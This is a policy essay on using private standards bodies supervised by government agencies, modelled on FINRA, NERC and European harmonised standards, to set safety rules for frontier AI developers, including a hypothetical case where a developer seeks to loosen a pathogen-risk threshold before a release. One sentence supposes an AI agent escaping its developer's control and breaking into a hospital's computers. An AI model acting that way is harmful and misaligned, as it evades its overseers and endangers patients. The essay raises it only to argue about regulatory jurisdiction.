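Under the private nondelegation doctrine in American constitutional law, Congress may let a private body help regulate others only if a government agency keeps the final say. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which industry boards proposed coal prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

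Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, used the doctrine against FINRA. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* sets out the history. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. It ordered Alpine to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and to stop the practices. In April 2023, while Alpine's appeal was pending, FINRA concluded that the firm had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times. It began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm.

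In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel the broker Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A later SEC ruling in Alpine's favour might have come too late, since a broker that can't trade may go out of business while it waits. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA’s Constitutionality* (2024) stresses that the ruling was narrow. The court did not decide Alpine's claim that FINRA's whole structure was unconstitutional. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the proceeding altogether.

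FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025, which left later challenges possible, as Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes. In April 2026, District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the case, holding that FINRA is a private body and always "subordinate to the SEC". Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

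Judge Howell left the appeals courts to decide whether firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). In June another appeals court ruled against a firm owner who had never registered with FINRA, but the court also questioned the lack of juries (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). A broker asked the Supreme Court in October to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026). FINRA has won most of these cases so far, but Congress would be copying a model whose legal position is unsettled.

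The doctrine would not restrict a voluntary AI club. But if a law required developers to get the club's approval before releasing a frontier model, a government agency would need the power to overrule the club. This protects the developers, but the doctrine gives the people who fall ill in the pathogen example no right to a stricter rule.

### Ordering a standard for the electricity grid

A supervisor that can only approve or reject proposals cannot set a rule if the private body proposes none. Congress addressed this problem in a 2005 law on the electricity grid. Standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The law provided for compulsory standards, the first of which took effect in 2007, and put the private body that writes them under the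 Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

NERC proposes a standard, and FERC approves it or sends it back. FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It used this power after gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California in April 2013. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for protecting important sites from physical attack. NERC delivered one in May. FERC approved it in November, about eight months after the order, but told NERC to revise some of the wording.

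FERC could not write the standard itself. The law requires it to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, and a weak proposal can pass between the two bodies repeatedly. A government supervisor of AI standards with FERC's powers could order the industry body to tighten a lax pathogen threshold, then order it again if the new one was still too lax. The SEC's power to change the text would avoid these repeated orders, but it would rely more on the agency's own expertise.

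### Europe's courts and private standards

In Europe, which has no equivalent of FINRA for AI, the law sets out what a product must achieve, and the European Commission asks private standards organisations such as CEN and CENELEC to fill in the technical detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a "harmonised standard" and carries the presumption of conformity. The Commission can refuse to publish the reference, and a national government or the European Parliament can object to a standard. If a standard is late or inadequate, the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". On paper, this gives the Commission a stronger remedy for a weak or missing standard than FERC has.

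Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made harmonised standards more like law. In the first, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The floors and ceilings cracked, repairs cost about €1.55 million, and the builder sued the supplier. Their contract required rock that met the Irish version of a European standard, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a document written by a private body. The court said it could, because the standard formed part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard and published its reference, and the standard had legal effects.

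This gives people with a case before a national court a way to get an official interpretation of a private standard. But the court was interpreting the standard and did not settle whether it could also strike one down for being too weak.

The second ruling concerned free access to standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish one, asked the Commission for four standards on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards bodies held copyright in them and sold copies. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law requires and check whether a toy meets the standard under which it is presumed safe, and that this public interest outweighed the commercial harm.

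The ruling covers only harmonised standards, and people still have to request access to them. The court did not abolish the copyright. The ruling could matter a good deal for AI, because many of the European drafts build on texts from ISO and IEC. These two organisations have since sued the Commission to limit the release of standards that contain their work. If they lose, someone in Brazil could read a rule for free that might otherwise cost hundreds of euros, though reading it would not give her the power to contest it.

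### Mark Thomas's design for AI

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for an AI version. Congress would have to pass a law to create it. Every developer with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join. The supervising agency would decide when to change that threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

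Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. A new independent governor would need support from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors, which is meant to exclude people either side distrusts. Member companies would elect the industry governors together. Thomas's earlier article gave every company its own seat, but he now thinks this would make it easier for one firm to push rules that hurt its rivals.

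The supervisor he proposes would combine the powers of FERC and the SEC. It could ask the industry for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the industry's answer was inadequate. He expects the threat of an imposed rule to be the main reason the industry writes adequate ones, since developers would rather write the rules themselves.

The private body's staff would examine how developers train, test and monitor their models, including models they use only internally. A developer could appeal a decision to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court. The supervisor could also punish developers directly or sanction the private body for neglecting its duties.

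In the pathogen example, the body would set the threshold for all the developers, so none could gain by choosing a laxer one. A model that scored above the threshold would have to pass further tests before release. If the developer released it without passing them, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. If the body did nothing, the supervisor could step in. This arrangement would go further than any that now exists for frontier models in the United States.

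Thomas would fund the body with a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass on the cost to their customers. A levy of 0.2 per cent on $100 billion of computing, for example, would raise $200 million, enough to employ 200 engineers for a year at his estimate of $1 million each. No single developer could cut off the body's funding by withholding its fee. Like Gujarat's central fund for pollution auditors, the levy would weaken the financial link between a company and the people who check it.

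### Objections to the design

The design depends heavily on the board's independence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn of "composition drift", where public members' conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from public priorities. They would go further than Thomas and keep all industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, while public-interest organisations carried out the evaluations. Separating these tasks seems wise, because setting the threshold requires a judgement about other people's lives that technical expertise can't settle.

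Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, objects to the whole idea. The US Constitution requires that people who exercise real executive power be appointed through a process that involves Congress and be removable by the president. FINRA's governors meet neither condition. Judge Howell rejected a similar argument in April, so courts may well reject this one too. But the objection challenges a central part of Thomas's plan. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so Thomas looks for independence in a private board whose members the president can't remove. Morgan thinks this protection from removal makes such a body unconstitutional.

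The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that a supervised body would stay quick. Each increase in supervision makes the body more accountable but also slower. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, hoped to let stock exchanges govern themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short. Courts may demand even closer supervision where a private body can put a firm out of business.

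FINRA's timetable supports this worry. Two months of comments followed by the SEC's full 240 days comes to about ten months, during which a developer might release several models. Thomas would let small changes, such as an updated test, take effect at once and give the supervisor time to suspend them. That works for changing the questions in a biology test, but it would be a bad way to raise the limit on how much help with pathogens a model may give, because outsiders most need time to contest that kind of change.

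Cato would instead have several smaller bodies. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks to the health department, with the government's AI testing centre setting minimum standards for all of them. A public agency would make the final decision to block a model or exclude a developer. Specialised agencies would understand the tests better, but responsibility for some dangers would be unclear. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into a hospital's computers, the case could fall under several bodies or none. Competition among evaluators would also give developers a reason to look for the most lenient one, as Cato acknowledges.

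### Foreign firms and foreign publics

Under Thomas's plan, foreign AI companies would have to follow the rules in the American market without a vote or a seat on the board. He argues that foreigners could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. He also argues that excluding foreign companies from rule-making is normal, since they already list their shares in New York under rules they had no part in writing.

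This is a reasonable answer to the companies, because they chose to enter the market, can comment on proposals, and can leave. They still have some claim to a say under the all-subjected principle, since the rules bind them. But Americans would have an obvious objection to letting a rival state's companies decide what is safe for them to use.

That answer is much weaker when given to the foreign public. Someone in Nairobi who might catch an engineered disease has not chosen to enter the American market and can't escape the risk. The argument about clearances doesn't apply to her either. Testers need secret information to find out how much a model helps an attacker, but nobody needs a clearance to say that a given risk of an epidemic is too high.

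Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organisations, partly because officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not trust a certificate from a body that American companies fund. But allied governments are the ones that already have the most influence in Washington. Kenya might not get a seat, and a seat for an undemocratic government would do little for its people.

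NERC shows that an American body can share rules across a border without giving foreigners full control. US law requires it to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico, and Canadian provinces enforce many of its standards through their own regulators. The provinces have a strong bargaining position because Canada and the United States share a grid, so a failure in Ontario can cause a blackout in New York. Most countries would have no comparable bargaining power with an AI regulator.

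### State measures and the White House accord

No federal law yet creates a supervised body for AI, and American officials' measures so far focus on auditors. California's SB 813, which was still a bill when Thomas described it in April 2026, would have a state commission license "independent verification organisations". AI companies that chose to be verified by one would gain some protection from liability. Thomas objected that a voluntary scheme can't restrain a company that stays out, and that developers would have no direct role in writing the standards.

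The second complaint is less persuasive, since companies can supply technical knowledge without helping to set their own limits. The liability protection is more worrying because a lawsuit is one of the few ways an injured third party can make a developer pay. A certificate that weakens such lawsuits should greatly improve safety in return.

The version of California's AB 1405 that legislators debated in 2025 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from 2027 and let people report auditors' misconduct to it. Such a register helps the state find bad auditors but does not determine which risks auditors should look for. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses the auditing of AI developers. The legislators who write such state laws and the officials who enforce them answer to the voters of a single state.

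The White House accord of September 2026 has a wider reach but is less binding. It gives no agency a legal power comparable to that of SB 813's commission, which could withdraw a licence, or the SEC, which can overturn FINRA's decisions. If a signatory missed the December deadline for hiring an auditor, the president could criticise it or stop buying from it, as he could without an accord.

### To whom the supervisors answer

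| Private rule-maker | Supervisor | Who can check the supervisor | What someone abroad can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | SEC | The president, Congress and federal courts | Comment on a proposed rule |
| NERC | FERC | The president, Congress and federal courts | Comment or complain; Canadians also have their own regulators |
| CEN and CENELEC | European Commission | The European Parliament, national governments and the Court of Justice | Ask to read a harmonised standard; work through a national standards body if their country has a link to the process |
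| Thomas's AI body | A new agency in the Commerce Department | The president, Congress and federal courts | Comment on a proposed rule |
| Signatories of the White House accord | None with legal power over the accord | Nobody, as far as the accord goes | Complain in public |

All these supervisors answer, directly or indirectly, to voters in the country or bloc that created them, which is a real gain for those voters. An American who thinks the pathogen threshold is too lax could press her representatives to question the supervisor, and could vote against a president who told it to ignore the problem. A Kenyan could submit a comment, which the supervisor might have to consider if it raised an important point, but she could not punish anyone for ignoring it.

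A government supervisor's duty can also conflict with its interests. An American agency might accept a safeguard that works well in English but badly in Swahili, because most of the failures would happen outside the United States. It might also loosen a rule to help American companies compete, which would be particularly likely in the Commerce Department because it traditionally promotes industry.

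For the long run, Thomas favours Google's idea that each country should test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. This would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every market. But people in a country with no frontier developer would depend on the judgement of the developer's home country, unless recognition came with a right to see the test results and refuse a model.

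## Which safeguards carry over to AI safety standards

Most plans for overseeing AI developers borrow from another industry, such as brokerage, nuclear power or aviation. But a safeguard may have worked there because of something AI lacks, so anyone who wants to borrow one should first answer three questions:

1. What failure did the safeguard correct?
2. What condition made it work?
3. Does that condition hold for advanced AI?

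Repeat measurements in Gujarat's pollution audits corrected a habit of inventing readings. They worked because two honest testers should get nearly the same number, which isn't true when testing whether an AI model helps with pathogens. Repeat tests could still catch an evaluator who never ran the test, but they would be much worse at catching one who chose questions that made the model look safe.

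### How AI developers differ from brokers

FINRA can expel one of its thousands of member firms without disturbing the market. An AI body with three members would lose a third of its membership by expelling one, and governments and hospitals might depend on that company's models. A rule that looks general could also suit one company's next release. But a body with so few members could watch each one closely. Thomas's levy could pay for 200 engineers, which is more than 60 per developer.

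Qualified evaluators are scarce too. Nguyen and colleagues describe people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource, and most of them work in the private sector. If only four organisations can test a model for help with pathogens, and two are excluded because they recently worked for its developer, a lottery can only choose between the other two. The developer then has an even chance of guessing which one will be chosen.

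They also point out that the science of assessing frontier AI is not settled. Models become too capable for the benchmarks to measure, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the system. A company that wants a looser threshold can therefore usually find a respectable scientific reason for it, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether that is the company's real reason.

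An AI evaluation might produce a finding that is itself a national security asset, which Nguyen and colleagues note no FINRA examination has ever done. A body with early access to every leading developer's models would also be a prime target for spies.

FINRA can order a broker to repay its customers, but nobody can undo deaths in an epidemic or recall model weights that people have already downloaded. An AI safeguard therefore has to work before a model is released. The people at risk also live in every country, whereas a broker's victims are mostly its own customers.

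### Seven safeguards

| Safeguard | Failure it corrected | What made it work | Does that hold for advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors paid from a pool | Pollution auditors invented readings to please the plants that hired them | Repeat measurements, and a regulator that punished the worst polluters | Partly. A pool can pay evaluators, but they are few and may disagree in good faith |
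| Balanced voting chambers | One interest could outvote the others on forestry rules | Organised members who could afford to negotiate, and disputes that could wait | Poorly. Most people at risk belong to no group, and models change quickly |
| Public majority on the board | Securities dealers ran their own regulator, which failed to stop them overcharging investors | Governors without industry ties, and an agency above them | Partly. Independent experts are scarce, but not every governor needs to be one |
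| Duty to answer objections with reasons | Global regulators overlooked outsiders | A reader with power over the body | Yes, once such a reader exists |
| Binding outside review | ICANN's board departed from its own policies | Written rules to apply, and a panel the board could not abolish alone | Yes for broken rules. For weak rules, only if the body's charter limits the risk |
| Supervisor's power to amend rules | An industry body could propose weak rules or none | Compulsory membership, and an agency that understood the subject | Not yet in the United States |
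| Penalties tied to insurance or market access | Companies ignored criticism from their peers | Companies that could not operate without a licence or membership | Market access, yes in large markets. Insurance, poorly for catastrophes |

Outside review and the duty to answer carry over best, because neither depends on having many developers or a perfect test. But review should be changed so that the old rule stays in force until the review ends. ICANN's first review took about 20 months, and by then an AI developer would have released its model and probably a successor.

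The evidence for a public majority is thin, since FINRA's public governors have often come from the securities industry. Filling the public seats on an AI board may still be easier than it looks. Thomas thinks governors need judgement and the courage to challenge a company more than a distinguished scientific record, because staff would design the tests. A retired judge or a public health official could serve.

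An American supervisor would need both a law and more expertise. The law professor Kevin Frazier argues in the abstract of a paper that existing government systems are not suited to detecting AI risks or evaluating developers' safeguards (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). An agency in that position could amend a rule but would have to rely on the industry's account of what the amendment did.

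Insurance gives a developer little incentive to prevent losses far larger than its cover. The $300 million safeguard from the earlier example would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion epidemic. If the developer had $1 billion of cover, the insurer's expected loss would be only $1 million, because it would pay no more than $1 billion. The insurer would cut the premium by about $1 million if the developer added the safeguard, so the developer wouldn't buy it for the discount.

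Insurance might still help with smaller, more frequent harms, such as AI agents breaking into websites, because insurers can collect a record of losses. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require the developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers these risks.

### A threshold loosened before a release

A hypothetical case shows how the safeguards would work together. A standards body with three member developers requires extra protections for any model that scores above 40 out of 100 on a test of how much it can help people work with pathogens. One member, Northgate, has a model that scores 46 and plans to release it in two weeks. Northgate asks the body to raise the limit to 50.

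Northgate argues that newer models score higher on the test mainly because they know more textbook facts. The test gives up to 40 points for textbook knowledge, which a beginner could look up anyway, and up to 60 for working out why an experiment has failed.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has published no procedure for such a request, so both timetables here are invented.

| | Industry-run body | Body with the safeguards |
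|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Northgate sends its request to the other members | The body publishes the request, the reasons, and the fact that an unreleased model scores between the two limits |
| Objections | Members' employees discuss it on day 4 | Anyone in any country can object until day 30 |
| Testing | The committee relies on Northgate's results | An evaluator drawn by lot and paid from a pool repeats the test by day 30 |
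| Reasons | None required | Staff answer the main objections in public by day 45 |
| Vote | The three members approve on day 10 | A board with a public majority votes on day 50 |
| Review | None | Outsiders have until day 64 to ask for a review. The panel and the supervising agency each decide by day 94 |
| Who can stop it | The other two members | The board, the panel or the agency |
| Earliest release without extra safeguards | Day 14 | Day 94 |

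Under the industry-run body, Northgate's two rivals are the only outsiders who can stop the change. Both expect their next models to score about 45, so they gain from it too. Thomas expects members to want their rivals scrutinised, because each rule burdens some companies more than others, but this change benefits all three. If a rival had a model ready that scored 38, it might well vote to keep the limit.

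Existing law would still apply. If Northgate changed its framework on day 10 to match the new limit, California would give it 30 days to publish the change, so the public might not read about it until day 40, almost four weeks after the release. The European Commission could challenge the framework if Northgate sold the model in Europe, but it might also act only after the release. An employee could leak the plan earlier, but would risk their job.

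Under the other design, a virologist in Nairobi reads the proposal on the day the body publishes it. On day 12 she asks how many of the extra points come from each part of the test. The evaluator publishes the breakdown without revealing any questions:

| | Textbook knowledge | Failed experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate's previous model | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| New model | 32 | 14 | 46 |

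Nine of the 11 extra points come from failed experiments, the part a beginner can't look up. Northgate was right that the body learns little from textbook questions, but those questions don't explain the higher score. A better reform would drop them and set a separate limit for the rest.

The board might approve the looser limit anyway. If the staff had ignored the virologist's question, she could ask the panel to send the decision back because the body had broken its duty to answer. That ground would not help her if the staff had replied that a higher risk was acceptable. To challenge that answer, she would need the body's charter to limit the risk itself, for example by banning any loosening of a pathogen rule unless strong evidence showed that the change would not make an attack more likely. The panel could then judge whether the evidence met the charter's standard. The agency could reject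 the change even if the panel found nothing wrong.

Northgate can still release its model on day 14 if it adds the safeguards that the existing rule requires. It has to wait for the review only if it releases the model without them, and that wait is at least 80 days longer than under the industry-run body.

### Delay, secrecy and capture

An eighty-day delay would be hard to justify for every rule, because a developer's rivals may release a better model in the meantime. The full procedure should therefore cover only changes that loosen a safeguard against catastrophic harm. The body could tighten a rule at once and hear objections afterwards. It shouldn't make the final decision on which changes count as loosening, because it could keep the test's limit at 40 but quietly replace some questions with harder ones, so that a more dangerous model would pass.

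Several checks in a row also block some harmless proposals. If the board, the panel and the agency each catch a dangerous proposal half the time, and their mistakes are independent, one dangerous proposal in eight gets through. If each also wrongly blocks a harmless proposal one time in ten, 27 per cent of harmless proposals fail. In practice all three would read the same test results and tend to make the same mistakes, so more dangerous proposals would pass and fewer harmless ones would fail than in this example. I think stopping more dangerous proposals is worth losing some harmless ones for a rule about epidemics, but not for the layout of an incident form.

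Secrecy causes less trouble in the Northgate case than one might expect, because the virologist needed to see the scores but not the questions. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of what a model can do. They want the levels fixed before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set a boundary. The body should also have to publish each decision and the main reasons for it. Otherwise the government could silence it, as the White House did with its own testing centre. Some members of the review panel would need clearance to see the questions.

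Advocacy groups, like companies, could capture the body. A well-funded group might file hundreds of objections, place its allies in the public seats and oppose every proposal to loosen a standard, including ones that would give doctors a useful model sooner. Keeping industry money out of the process, as Nguyen and colleagues want, would not prevent this, because a foundation that campaigns about AI risk is outside the industry but still not neutral.

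The safeguards reduce this danger by giving outside groups a right to object but no veto. If the staff received 300 copies of the same objection, they could answer them all with one reply. Groups that take part should disclose their funders, and public governors should serve limited terms. Developers also need a way to challenge rules that have become too strict, because obsolete rules will accumulate if only outside groups can bring a case.

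### Companies that refuse to join

A voluntary body with all these safeguards would probably attract fewer members than the industry-run one. Northgate could leave on day 1 and release its model on day 14. Meta, whose chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown, might never join.

Refusal can have reasons other than carelessness. 李 reports that some in the industry fear the Standards Authority will become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers who have little say in its standards. A small company might also be unable to afford the tests.

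Compulsory rules enforced through control of market access would deal with most of this. Thomas would forbid cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model in the United States until the self-regulatory body had certified the version they planned to offer. The supervising agency would keep a register of approved models with public weights and test them at public expense. He concedes that a determined user will still get hold of an unapproved model, but he thinks businesses account for most use and would obey. This answer is weaker for the pathogen example, because the attacker is a determined user.

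Congress would have to pass a law for this. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The agreement would protect them from antitrust claims. The government could then buy only from companies that followed the resulting standards. That would give a company like Northgate a reason to stay, but one that sold little to the government could still leave.

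*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight. Northgate supports this argument because its members can easily leave. The board, the pool of evaluators and the duty to give reasons all lose their force if a member can leave the day before a vote.

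### Standing for people abroad

The virologist in Nairobi could object because the invented body accepted comments from anyone. To stop the change, she needed the panel or an American agency to agree with her. Several proposals would give people outside the host country a stronger position.

*Reserved seats.* Two foreign members on a board of 15, in seats like those Nguyen and colleagues propose, would lose most disputed votes, but they would see proposals early and could warn people at home. They would have more influence if either could send a loosened rule to the review panel without having to show that it harmed them personally. Choosing them is the hard part. A regional health agency such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention could nominate someone who understands epidemics, though it answers to governments, some of them undemocratic.

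*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI developers and national governments. Organisers usually choose the members of such assemblies largely by lottery, so they don't have to decide who speaks for people without an organisation. An assembly could reasonably decide how much risk of an epidemic is acceptable and leave the test to specialists. But it would be slow to convene, and a developer could ignore it unless a government or a standards body had agreed to follow its decisions.

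*Complaint rights.* A right to ask for a review is cheaper and doesn't require anyone to represent the whole world. ICANN already hears cases from foreigners whom its decisions materially affect. A pathogen rule could affect almost everybody, so to avoid hearing the same case repeatedly, the review panel could pick one strong complaint, let others add evidence to it, and apply the result to everyone. The standards body should pay for translation and a lawyer, or only rich foreigners and campaign groups would use the right.

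Under mutual recognition, a country that accepts another's approval of a model should still be able to add its own tests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, for example, tests whether safeguards hold up in languages other than English, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. A foreign approval should also lapse when the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues want a similar rule for audits, in which every audit lists the assumptions behind its findings and the findings lapse when those assumptions stop being true.

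*Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), a Greek translation of Trager's essay in *Foreign Affairs*, proposes a new international body that would judge countries instead of companies. Trager draws on aviation and shipping, but his most detailed model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The task force began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. It checks whether each country's laws and regulators work, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fall short on a grey or black list. Banks then charge those countries more or stop dealing with them. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

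Under Trager's plan, members of an international body would agree on AI safety standards and trade AI technology only with countries that met them. The Netherlands could refuse to export its chipmaking machines to a country listed as falling short. The body could check most compliance from public laws, with help from data supplied by computing companies. Trager thinks governments could set it up within months. Such a body can also act fast when it has to, as the Financial Action Task Force did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

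His body would catch a country with no rule on pathogens, but it would be less likely to notice a single bad decision like Northgate's, made under a good rule. It could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. About 160 of the jurisdictions that follow the task force's standards are not among its 40 members, and a listing can cut off investment. If the AI version listed Kenya for lacking a regulator, Kenyans could lose access to useful models even though no frontier developer works there. The trade limits should apply only to countries that host frontier developers or the computers they train on.

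Political support for international oversight is mixed. In September, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in calling for binding government oversight to replace corporate self-regulation, The Straits Times reports. The same article quotes Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, as saying that cyber security can't be handed over to international institutions. Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A coalition could start sooner than a universal body, but it might leave out the countries with the least protection. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* points out that the United Nations has universal membership and more legitimacy in poorer countries.

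None of these governments would have to agree to a right to complain. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could write one into the Standards Authority's rules before the Authority launches, and let people in any country use it.
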